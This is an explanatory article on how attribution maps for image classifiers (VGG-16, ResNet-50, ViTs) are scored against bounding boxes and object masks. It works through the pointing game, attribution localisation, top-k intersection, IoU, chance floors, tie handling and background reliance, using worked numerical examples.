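# Localisation metrics for attribution maps in vision transformers and convolutional networks

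## What are attribution maps, and what does it mean for one to localise?

An attribution map is an array that gives each pixel or patch of an image a score for its part in one prediction by an image classifier. Researchers usually show it as a heatmap over the image. A map localises well if its high scores fall on the object or region that should matter for the prediction, and a localisation metric measures this by comparing the map with an annotation drawn by people. Attribution maps belong to explainable AI, the study of why trained models produce the outputs they do. Most of the methods were developed for convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. Vision transformers (ViTs) have since taken over much of that role, but they work quite differently inside, so a method or a score may not mean the same thing for both.

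*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a photograph of a cat and a dog as an example. The classifier gives the image a score for every class, including "tiger cat" and "boxer", and an attribution map explains one of those scores at a time. The paper's method, also called Grad-CAM, produces a map for "tiger cat" that highlights the cat but not the dog, and a map for "boxer" that highlights the dog. An older method, guided backpropagation, produces nearly identical maps for the two classes, so its maps cannot show why the network scored them differently.

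The target is either a bounding box, which is the rectangle around the labelled object, or an object mask, which marks exactly the object's pixels. The choice matters a good deal because a map can highlight an area well inside the box and still miss the object. ImageNet-S adds object masks to pictures from ImageNet, the standard classification dataset with 1,000 classes. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) measured 1,000 ImageNet-S validation images and found that the boxes cover 59% of the picture on average and the masks 18%.

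### From pixels to a class score

Many comparisons use the same three trained networks, or backbones: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Each typically takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns one score per class. The layers between input and output determine where a method can extract a map and how coarse that map will be.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-16. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, and one filter's responses at every position form a feature map. VGG-16 has thirteen such layers in five blocks, all with 3 by 3 filters. Max-pooling after each block keeps the largest value in every 2 by 2 square, halving the width and height. After four halvings, the last block works on a 14 by 14 grid with 512 feature maps. Three fully connected layers follow the fifth halving. Every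 unit in them takes input from every position, so they have no spatial layout to display.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, which uses shortcut connections to add a block's input to its output, making very deep networks easier to train. Its last stage produces 2,048 feature maps, each a 7 by 7 grid. Global average pooling takes the mean of each map over its 49 positions, and a single fully connected layer turns the 2,048 means into class scores. The path from grid to score is short and simple, since every position has equal weight in the mean.

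*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT, which cuts an image into square patches instead of passing it through a convolutional stack. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 by 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A linear projection turns each patch into a vector, called a patch token, and the network adds a learned position code to it. The network also adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. All 197 tokens then pass through twelve layers in ViT-B/16. In each layer, self-attention updates every token with a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, using weights that depend on their contents. Twelve attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. A small network then processes each token separately. The classifier takes only the final class token as input, so a patch can affect the prediction only through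 information that attention carries from its token to the class token.

Laying the 196 tokens out as a 14 by 14 picture assumes that a patch token deep in the network still represents its own patch. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared final-layer tokens with the input patches and found each most similar to the patch at its own position, although tokens at the image's edge also resembled other edge patches. This gives the assumption some support.

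Cells in the final grid are 16 input pixels apart in VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, and 32 apart in ResNet-50. Any map read from that grid therefore has a quarter as many cells on ResNet-50 as on the other two, regardless of the quality of the explanation.

### How the methods assign scores

The simplest maps use derivatives. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, where the weight on a pixel gives its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates its class score near any given image. The weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass computes them all. The map's value at each pixel is the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels. High values mark the pixels where a tiny change would change the score most.

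Sensitivity to tiny changes is not the same as contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the only input there is gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline input x′, often a black image, to the actual image x:

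$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions then sum exactly to F(x) − F(x′), a property they call completeness. However, a pixel that equals the baseline gets zero attribution, whatever its role. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, describe the equivalent problem with multiplying gradients by pixel values, where a black ball on a white background never shows up if black is 0. Their method addresses a different problem, the speckle in raw gradient maps. They found that derivatives change sharply between images that people can't tell apart, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well on an Inception network, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

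Grad-CAM starts inside the network instead of at the pixels. Let $y^c$ be the score for class c before the final softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities), $A^k$ the k-th feature map of the chosen layer and Z its number of positions. Then

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The average gradient $\alpha_k^c$ measures how strongly feature map k raises the class score. The weighted sum of the feature maps gives one coarse map, and the ReLU removes its negative values, which probably belong to other classes. Interpolation then enlarges the result to image size. Selvaraju and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layer because its features are class-specific and still have positions. On a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, like ResNet-50, the $\alpha$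 weights match the classifier's weights up to a constant factor. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers after its feature maps, so one weight per map only approximates that map's effect on the score. For a ViT, practitioners reshape the patch tokens into a grid and treat that as the feature maps.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself. In the scheme of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the output neuron starts with relevance equal to the class score. Each neuron k then hands its relevance $R_k$ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied, which is its activation $a_i$ times the connecting weight $w_{ik}$:

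$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each neuron adds up the relevance it receives and passes the total back to its inputs, until the relevance reaches the pixels. If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 8 and −2, they receive relevance 8 and −2, which still adds up to 6. The negative share marks evidence against the class. This conservation from layer to layer is exact when the network has no bias terms or the rule leaves them out, according to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021). Bach and colleagues define LRP by such constraints rather than by a single algorithm, so LRP is a family of methods. The αβ-rule, for instance, redistributes positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by α and β. Layer normalisation and softmax attention break conservation, as *Playing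 the Network Backward* (2026) explains, so transformers need adapted rules.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can produce different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function, because its result depends on how each network is implemented. This is a defect if an explanation should depend on the function alone, but it seems less clearly a defect if the aim is to trace how a particular network arrived at its score.

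Perturbation methods ignore the wiring altogether and watch what the score does when parts of the image disappear. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divides the image into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels, and greys out random subsets of them. It records the class score for each altered copy and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels are present, with more weight on copies close to the original. The coefficients are the attributions. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the same kind of regression but changes the weights. With M superpixels, a copy that keeps s of them gets the weight

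$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

so copies with almost everything or almost nothing left count most. Under these weights the coefficients are Shapley values, a notion from game theory: the change in score when a superpixel joins the picture, averaged over every order in which the superpixels could arrive. Fifty superpixels already allow about 10¹⁵ subsets, so in practice users sample.

Superpixels bias localisation because their borders tend to follow visible edges. A LIME map can therefore trace a cat's outline neatly, whatever the classifier responded to. Superpixels also cannot express every explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a decision that no set of superpixels explains.

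Attention rollout, introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), is the simplest method made for transformers. In each layer, it averages the attention matrices of all heads, then mixes the result half and half with the identity matrix, which stands for the shortcut connection that carries each token forward unchanged. It then multiplies these matrices through the layers. The class token's row of the product, without its entry for the class token itself, gives one number per patch. The calculation uses no class score, so on the photograph of the cat and the dog, rollout would return the same map for "tiger cat" and "boxer". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes rollout as not explicitly class-discriminative.

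### Object, evidence and map

Early localisation scores measured how well attribution maps could find objects. Simonyan and colleagues entered their gradient maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where the task was to name an object and draw a box around it. Their network, trained only on image labels, had an error of 46.4% with five guesses per image, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was not restricted to image labels. Selvaraju and colleagues later reported a single-guess localisation error of 56.5% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, compared with 61.1% for gradient maps. Contests like this define the correct answer as the object's position, regardless of why the classifier chose its label.

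Judging a map as an explanation is harder, and for years people mostly did it by eye. Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 random images and preferred maps whose highlights stayed on the object, but they conceded that there was no ground truth and that the speckle might accurately reflect the network. Scoring maps against object masks is at least repeatable, and it can cover thousands of images without running the classifier again once the maps are made. Engineers now use attributions to find and correct spurious behaviour in vision models, so a misleading map can lead them to correct the wrong thing.

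But such a score conflates where the object is, what the model used, and whether the map shows what the model used. An annotator can determine where the object is, but what the model used depends on the trained network and can be surprising. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. It relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. An image classifier can also rely on background, sometimes with good reason. For a picture of a cabbage butterfly, for example, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf.

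An attribution map is faithful if it shows what the model used. Researchers usually test this by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how much the class score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may fall only because the network was not trained on images with missing pixels. Faithful methods can also disagree even when the function is fully known. One example is min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller input, while Shapley values split the credit equally because the output stays at zero unless both inputs rise. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two answers somewhat subjective.

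A localisation metric compares an attribution map with the location of the object, not with the evidence the classifier used. Suppose the map for a cat photograph highlights the sofa. The classifier may have learned that cats lie on sofas, in which case the map is right but gets a low score. Or the classifier may have used the cat and the method put the attribution in the wrong place, in which case the score is just as low. High scores are ambiguous too, because a map that favours the middle of every picture will do well wherever photographers centred their subject, even if the classifier used the sofa.

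## How is a map scored against an object mask?

Localisation scores compare two arrays of the same size. The attribution map has a value $a_i$ for each of the image's $d$ pixels. The object mask has $m_i = 1$ for pixels on the object and $m_i = 0$ for the rest, so the sum of the $m_i$, written $|m|$, is the object's area in pixels. Some scores use only the map's highest pixel, some use a set of high pixels, and some use every value. They can disagree sharply about the same map, and a picture of sixteen pixels is enough to show it:

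$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 4 & 3 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 2 & 1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The object is the 2 by 2 square in the middle, with values 4, 3, 2 and 1. Eleven of the 12 pixels around it have the value 0.5. The other, in a corner, has the value 5, which is higher than any value on the object.

### Five scores for one map

The pointing game looks at a single pixel. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced it with a simple rule: find the map's highest pixel and count a hit if it lies on an annotated object of the right class. In symbols,

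$$\mathrm{PG} = m_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i a_i$$

The highest pixel on the small map is the corner, so the result is a miss. Zhang and colleagues liked the rule because it needs little processing of the map and doesn't require the map to cover the whole object. They computed the hit rate within each category and averaged over categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. *Playing the Network Backward* averages over images instead.

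Zhang and colleagues also gave each method the true label, so the classifier's mistakes didn't affect the score. Nishankar and colleagues explained the predicted class, so for a misclassified image they compared a map for one class with an object from another class.

Attribution localisation (AL) uses the whole map. It is the share of the total attribution that falls on the object:

$$\mathrm{AL} = \frac{\sum_i a_i m_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

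In the example, the object mask contains 10 of the map's total attribution of 20.5, so AL is 0.49. The map fails the pointing game even though nearly half its attribution is on the object.

This ratio has several names. *Playing the Network Backward* attributes it to Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020), who compared LRP rules by the share of relevance inside bounding boxes. Wang and colleagues (2020), also using boxes, called it the energy-based pointing game in their Score-CAM paper. Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) called it relevance mass accuracy in CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark built from synthetic scenes. Nishankar and colleagues keep the name "energy-based pointing game" but measure inside exact masks, so a reader can't tell from the name whether the target was a box or a mask. Using exact masks makes their score nearly the same as the AL in *Playing the Network Backward*.

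Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, proposed almost the same score. They first widen the mask by about four pixels in every direction with a 9 by 9 kernel, because the classifier may use an object's outer edge.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) used an early measure related to AL to study how much a classifier relies on context, rather than to score maps. It compared the relevance outside the bounding box with the relevance inside it for the 20 categories of the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset. If both quantities are plain sums and r is the ratio of outside to inside, then AL is 1/(1 + r). The comparison indicated that context mattered little for aeroplanes and sheep.

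Top-k intersection takes the k highest pixels and counts how many lie on the object. *Playing the Network Backward* follows Theiner and colleagues (2022) here. If π lists the pixels from the highest value to the lowest,

$$\mathrm{TK}_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k} m_{\pi(r)}$$

With k = 4, the example's highest pixel values are 5, 4, 3 and 2. Three of them are on the object, so the score is 0.75. For real images, *Playing the Network Backward* sets k to 1,000, which is 2% of a 224 by 224 image and about the area of one cell in ResNet-50's final grid or four ViT-B/16 patches. A map can't score 1 on an object of fewer than 1,000 pixels, and it can score 1 on a large object by covering only a small part of it.

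Relevance rank accuracy, also from CLEVR-XAI, removes this dependence on a fixed k by setting k to the object's own area:

$$\mathrm{RRA} = \frac{1}{|m|}\sum_{r=1}^{|m|} m_{\pi(r)}$$

The object in the example has four pixels, so the score is again 0.75. A perfect score now requires every object pixel to rank above every background pixel.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares regions. It keeps the set $B_t$ of pixels with values above a threshold t and divides its overlap with the object M by the area the two cover together:

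$$\mathrm{IoU}_t = \frac{|B_t \cap M|}{|B_t \cup M|}$$

IoU depends heavily on the threshold t, which researchers often choose using validation images. In the example, setting t to half the maximum keeps the pixels with values 5, 4 and 3, for an IoU of 2/5 = 0.40. Setting t to the map's mean, 1.28, also keeps the pixel with value 2 and raises IoU to 0.60. Lowering t to 0.75 adds the last object pixel and raises IoU to 0.80.

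| Score | Part of the map it uses | Result for the example | Expected from a random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Highest pixel | 0 (miss) | 0.25 |
| AL | All values | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Top-4 intersection | Four highest pixels | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | As many high pixels as the object has | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| IoU, threshold at the mean | Pixels above the threshold | 0.60 | Depends on the threshold |

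### Peak, mass and extent

Real maps show the same disagreements as this artificial example. Raatikainen and Rahtu give two maps for a ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches. One explains "zebra" and the other "person". The pointing game can't separate them because both have their highest pixel on the right object, yet the zebra map has 61.6% of its attribution inside the widened mask and the person map only 14.7%. The pointing game can also be too harsh. The highest pixel of their "horse" map narrowly misses the horse, although 64.6% of the map's attribution is on it.

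The choice of metric can change a comparison between networks. Raatikainen and Rahtu tested six attribution methods on each network using the COCO dataset. The best pointing-game result was 38.0% for ResNet-50 and 34.2% for ViT-B/32. When they scored the same maps by the share of attribution inside the object mask, the best results were 30.5% for ResNet-50 and 30.6% for ViT-B/32. They suspect that the pointing game hides how coarse the maps from late convolutional layers are.

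A weakness of AL is that it doesn't require the map to cover the object. A map that puts all its attribution on one pixel of a cat's ear gets an AL of 1 and a hit in the pointing game, but its IoU would be close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues saw this difference with two versions of their method. Excitation Backprop passes a probability down from the class score through positive weights only, so it is equivalent to LRP's αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0. The contrastive version subtracts, for example, a map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", leaving the parts specific to elephants. On GoogLeNet, an earlier convolutional network, this subtraction raised the pointing-game score on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 79.3% to 85.1%.

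Then they tested both versions on about 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They thresholded each map at a multiple of its mean, drew the tightest box around the remaining pixels and counted an error if its IoU with the annotated box was below 0.5. The contrastive version did much worse, with an error rate of 57.0% against 38.7% for the plain version. It usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, which works well for picking a point on the object but poorly for outlining all of it. The better map therefore depends on whether the user wants to find the part that distinguishes the class or the full extent of the object.

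A single stray pixel can also stretch a box drawn from a map. In the sixteen-pixel example, a threshold at the mean gives a 3 by 3 box that reaches the corner. Its IoU with the object's box is 4/9, or 0.44. No other threshold gives a higher IoU, so the example would count as an error whichever threshold is used.

### Signs and scaling

AL is a share only if all the values are non-negative. Integrated Gradients and most forms of LRP produce signed maps, where negative values mark evidence against the class. *Playing the Network Backward* and Nishankar and colleagues both take absolute values before scoring, so evidence for and against the class counts equally.

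Suppose the corner pixel in the example were −5, meaning that the method treats it as strong evidence against the class. With absolute values, the pointing game still gives a miss and AL stays at 0.49. If negative values are set to zero, the highest pixel is on the object and AL rises to 10/15.5 = 0.65. Summing the signed values gives an AL of 10/10.5 = 0.95. If the corner were −6, this last result would exceed 1 and could not be interpreted as a share.

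On the photograph of a cat and a dog, a signed map for "tiger cat" might reasonably have negative values on the dog. Taking absolute values counts these as attribution outside the target, which lowers the score. Dropping negative values isn't obviously right either, because *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) found that pixels with negative contributions, which don't all lie in the background, also matter to the network's decision and help to locate the object.

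Grad-CAM's ReLU has already removed the negative values, so taking absolute values does not change its map. For LRP and Integrated Gradients, the same step lowers the score when evidence against the class lies outside the object.

Taking the magnitude of a plain gradient map removes even the difference between a class and its opposite, because the gradient for "not an elephant" is the gradient for "elephant" with every sign reversed. When Zhang and colleagues tried their contrastive subtraction on gradient magnitudes, the result was zero everywhere.

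Maps may also be processed in other ways before they are scored. Zhang and colleagues merged a gradient's three colour channels by keeping the largest absolute value, because the mean gave worse results. They also blurred the gradient and LRP maps slightly, which improved the scores a little, probably because a single bright pixel can determine the result in the pointing game.

Many pipelines then rescale the map. Dividing by the maximum does not change AL, since the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Min-max scaling changes AL because it first subtracts the lowest value. In the example, this removes 0.5 from every pixel and leaves 8 on the object out of a total of 12.5. AL rises from 0.49 to 0.64, although the ranking of the pixels stays the same.

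The size of the change follows from a short calculation. Let p = |m|/d be the object's share of the image, ā the map's mean and c its lowest value. After subtracting c, the new score AL′ satisfies

$$\mathrm{AL}' - p = (\mathrm{AL} - p)\,\frac{\bar a}{\bar a - c}$$

Subtraction multiplies the distance between a map's score and p, so scores above p rise and scores below p fall. In the example, the factor is 1.64. For a nearly flat map, c is close to ā and the factor can become very large, so tiny differences dominate the result.

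This is one reason the masked scores in the two 2026 comparisons aren't quite the same quantity. *Playing the Network Backward* divides by the largest absolute value, while Nishankar and colleagues use min-max scaling. The effect on their results is probably small, because they compute the masked score only for gradient and Grad-CAM-type maps, which usually have some pixels at or near zero. It could matter more for diffuse maps such as those from attention rollout. The pointing game, top-k intersection and relevance rank accuracy depend only on the order of the pixels, so neither scaling changes them.

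### Resizing, cropping and margins

The classifier receives a 224 by 224 image, but the photograph usually has a different shape. Nishankar and colleagues resize the whole picture to that square, which may distort the object but doesn't change its share of the image. *Playing the Network Backward* uses a 224 by 224 crop from the centre. For PASCAL VOC images, it first scales the shorter side to 256 pixels and then applies the same crop to the mask.

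For a photograph with sides in the ratio 4:3, this crop keeps about 57% of the image. An object that fills 18% of the original and lies entirely within the crop fills 31% of the cropped image. Even a map with no information would then have an AL of 0.31 on that image, up from 0.18. Objects near the edge can be partly or completely cropped out. On PASCAL VOC 2012, 123 of 3,422 samples had no part of the object inside the crop, and the experimenters excluded them because the scores are undefined without a target.

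The map often needs enlarging as well. On ResNet-50, one cell of Grad-CAM's grid corresponds to 1,024 input pixels. Suppose the method puts all its attribution into one cell and the object is a 500-pixel bird inside that cell. If enlargement repeats the cell's value, AL can't exceed 0.49. Smooth interpolation spreads the attribution further. The score is low because the cell is larger than the bird, even though all the attribution was in the best available cell.

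Some researchers compensate by enlarging the target. Zhang and colleagues added a 15-pixel margin around each annotated region to compare coarse maps more fairly with fine ones. This multiplies the area of a 50 by 50 box by about 2.6. The smaller margin of Raatikainen and Rahtu would multiply it by about 1.35. Margins make the comparison less dependent on grid size, but they also make the target easier to hit by accident, especially when the object is small.

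### Chance floors

A localisation score should be compared with the score of a map that carries no information about the image. If every pixel has the same value, AL equals the object's share of the image, |m|/d. If the values are random, |m|/d is the probability that the highest pixel falls on the object, and also the expected value of top-k intersection and relevance rank accuracy. In the example, |m|/d is 4/16, so the chance level is 0.25 and an AL of 0.49 is about twice that.

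An average over a dataset mixes images with very different floors. An AL of 0.5 is ten times the floor for a bird that covers 5% of its picture, but no better than a blank map for a bus that covers half of it. Raatikainen and Rahtu report small objects separately. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the share of attribution inside the target was 30.5% over all objects but only 11.9% for objects that cover less than a tenth of the image, partly because smaller objects have a lower floor.

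Random maps may still be too weak a baseline for datasets where photographers centred their subject. Zhang and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the image and always points at the centre. It scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, where the targets were boxes. LRP on CNN-S, an improved version of the early network AlexNet, scored 68.1%, which might suggest that the method localised quite well if the centre baseline were not reported.

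They also made a harder subset, where boxes of the target class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. This subset is a better test of the maps because the centre baseline fell to 42.6%. The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop on GoogLeNet fell from 85.1% to 72.3%, but its lead over the baseline nearly doubled, from 15.6 to 29.7 percentage points.

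### Why bounding boxes saturate

Boxes add to these problems because they include so much background. ImageNet-S boxes cover 59% of the average picture, so a random pixel should score about 0.59, and Nishankar and colleagues measured 0.61. A map can therefore score at most about 0.4 above chance, and a compact map near the middle of the picture can get most of that 0.4.

On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92. Five combinations of method and network reached 1.00. All five involve Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each position separately, on networks newer than the original ViT. Nishankar and colleagues then measured the share of attribution inside the exact mask:

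| Method and network | Highest pixel in the box | Attribution in the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM, MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM, MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++, Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM++, MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Chance floor | 0.59 | 0.18 |

The maps that scored 1.00 place only 50% to 60% of their attribution on the object, so they can still be improved. They do better than a random map, which would place 18% there, and a map that filled the average box evenly, which would place about 31% there because less than a third of that box is object.

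A bug could also have kept the scores near the top, but this is less likely because the same code gave Grad-CAM++ a score of 0.44 on EfficientViT-B1, well below chance. Scoring with the box also hides differences at the low end. Plain gradient maps on ViT-B/16 score 0.65 with the box, which looks barely better than the random 0.61. With the mask they score 0.30 against a floor of 0.18, which more clearly suggests that they carry some information about where the object is.

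The drop from 1.00 to about 0.5 has two causes, though, because the experiment replaces the box with a mask and also replaces the highest pixel with the share of all attribution. Results for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 give a rough idea of how much each change contributes. Nishankar and colleagues report 0.98 for the highest pixel in the box and 0.58 for attribution in the mask. *Playing the Network Backward* reports the intermediate score, 0.873 for the highest pixel in the mask, along with 0.664 for attribution in the mask. These numbers come from different images and different trained copies of ResNet-50, so they can't give an exact split, but they suggest that the switch from one pixel to the whole map accounts for more of the drop than the switch from box to mask.

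### Ties

The pointing game assumes that a map has one highest pixel. Superpixel methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP give the same value to every pixel in a region, so a thousand pixels can tie for the maximum. Quantus, the library both 2026 comparisons use for scoring, counts a hit if any tied pixel lies on the object. If the object is a cat, a highest-scoring superpixel that is mostly sofa but includes part of the cat's tail therefore counts as a hit.

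*Playing the Network Backward* measures how much this matters. One test replaces the rule with the chance that a single pixel, drawn at random from the tied ones, lies on the object. If M(a) is the set of tied pixels, that chance is |M(a) ∩ M| / |M(a)|, the fraction of the winning region that is actually object. Another test averages every map over 16 by 16 cells before scoring, so that all methods have the same resolution. These are results for ViT-B/16 on 565 ImageNet-S test images:

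| Method | Tied pixels (median) | Any tied pixel may hit | One tied pixel at random | After averaging over cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,031 | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 1,104 | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| Attention rollout | 256 | 0.565 | 0.516 | 0.565 |
| LRP-γ | 1 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.835 |

KernelSHAP leads clearly under the original rule. With one random pixel, it falls behind LRP-γ, a version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions, and LIME drops from above LRP-γ to below SmoothGrad. KernelSHAP also loses its advantage on the convolutional networks, where its score falls from 0.954 to 0.826 on VGG-16 and from 0.965 to 0.825 on ResNet-50. On VGG-16 it is still close to the best method, which scores 0.832.

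KernelSHAP's top-k intersection supports the same conclusion. With k = 1,000 it is 0.823 on ViT-B/16, close to the 0.833 for a random tied pixel. The two scores should be similar because the 1,000 highest pixels come mostly from the highest-scoring superpixel. For this method, both roughly measure what fraction of that superpixel lies on the object, whereas the tie rule measured whether the superpixel touched the object at all.

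Averaging over cells has the opposite effect on fine-grained maps, raising the score of LRP-γ from 0.873 to 0.968 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.692 to 0.908 on VGG-16. Some of this increase must come from smoothing out isolated bright pixels, but the larger target also helps. Attention rollout keeps its original score of 0.565, which suggests that a cell still counts as a hit when only part of it lies on the object. Averaging therefore makes the comparison between methods more even, but with a lenient criterion for all of them.

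Ties can also depend on the method used to enlarge the map. Rollout's 256 tied pixels are one 16 by 16 patch. The Grad-CAM maps in the same comparison were also coarse, but bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring cells and usually leaves a single highest pixel. Grad-CAM's score on ResNet-50 falls only from 0.873 to 0.862 under the random draw. Nishankar and colleagues describe their pointing game as using one highest pixel, but they too used Quantus, so their LIME scores may include some of the same advantage.

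## Does the labelled object show where the evidence is?

An object mask is a fair target only if the classifier bases its decision on the object. Suppose a network takes 70% of its evidence for "cat" from the cat and 30% from the sofa. A map that shows this exactly has an attribution localisation (AL) of 0.70. A program that outlines cats without any access to the network would produce a map with a higher AL of 1.

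The mask can also be too large. If the network recognises cats by the head alone, a map that marks only the head is right but gets a low IoU. Filling in the rest of the cat would raise the IoU and make the map less accurate.

### How much classifiers use the background

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 trained models on ImageNet-S pictures, including ResNets, ViTs and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points when they cut out the objects and placed them on black, white or noise backgrounds. The missing context may not account for the whole drop, because a cut-out on black is an unusual picture, although the three backgrounds gave similar results.

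They also did the reverse, removing the object and filling the hole with plausible scenery. Six representative models still named the missing object correctly in 13.3% of these pictures on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. With five guesses, the best of the 35 models reached about 40%. The highest values came from BEiT, a transformer family, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional family, so heavy use of the background doesn't seem to be limited to one architecture.

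In a third test, Bersch and colleagues pasted objects into other scenes to make 953,862 composites. They ranked the pairings by how similar the classifiers' weights for the object's class were to their weights for the class the scene came from. Average accuracy was 14.5 points lower in scenes from the 25 least similar classes than in scenes from the 25 most similar. The gap was still 9.9 points after they adjusted for placement, size and the difficulty of individual objects and scenes. All 35 models showed the decline.

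Bersch and colleagues applied ViT-B/16's final classifier to each patch token separately. In some of the composites that the model misclassified, the classifier gave the right class for many patch tokens but a wrong one for the class token. The right class was among the class token's top five in 98.7% of these cases. A map built from patch tokens could therefore locate the object very well even when the network's answer was not based on that object.

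Researchers have long known that image classifiers use backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and trained networks on the backgrounds alone. These networks were right 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks trained on the complete pictures gave about 35% of the test images the right label with their own background and the wrong label with a random one. A faithful map for such an image should probably give the background some credit.

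Nobody therefore knows what AL a perfect map would get on ImageNet-S. That score is presumably below 1, and it may differ between two networks even with the same attribution method.

### Grids of photographs

One way round the problem is to build a picture in which the evidence for a class has a known location. In the grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021, the experimenter joins n × n photographs of different classes into one large picture. A 2 by 2 grid might show a cat, a bus, a piano and a bird. The method then produces a map for "cat", and the score is the share of positive attribution in the cat's cell. If the picture has d pixels, $a_i$ is the map's value at pixel i and C is the cat's cell,

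$$\mathrm{GPG} = \frac{\sum_{i \in C}\max(a_i,\,0)}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\max(a_i,\,0)}$$

This grid score is AL with negative values set to zero and the whole cell as the mask. An even map scores 1/n² on an n by n grid, which is 0.25 for a 2 by 2 grid. This chance score is the same for every grid of a given size, whereas the chance score for object masks changes with the size of the object. If a network uses the sofa behind a cat to recognise the cat, the map's score does not fall, because the sofa is inside the cat's cell. Favouring the middle of a 2 by 2 grid does not raise the score, because the four cells meet there.

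The test assumes that the other cells contain no evidence for the cat. To make this likely, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) uses only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence when shown alone. The assumption can still fail, as in one of the paper's grids, which has two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The features of one dog affect the network's score for the other, so a map that highlights both may well be right even though it gets a low localisation score.

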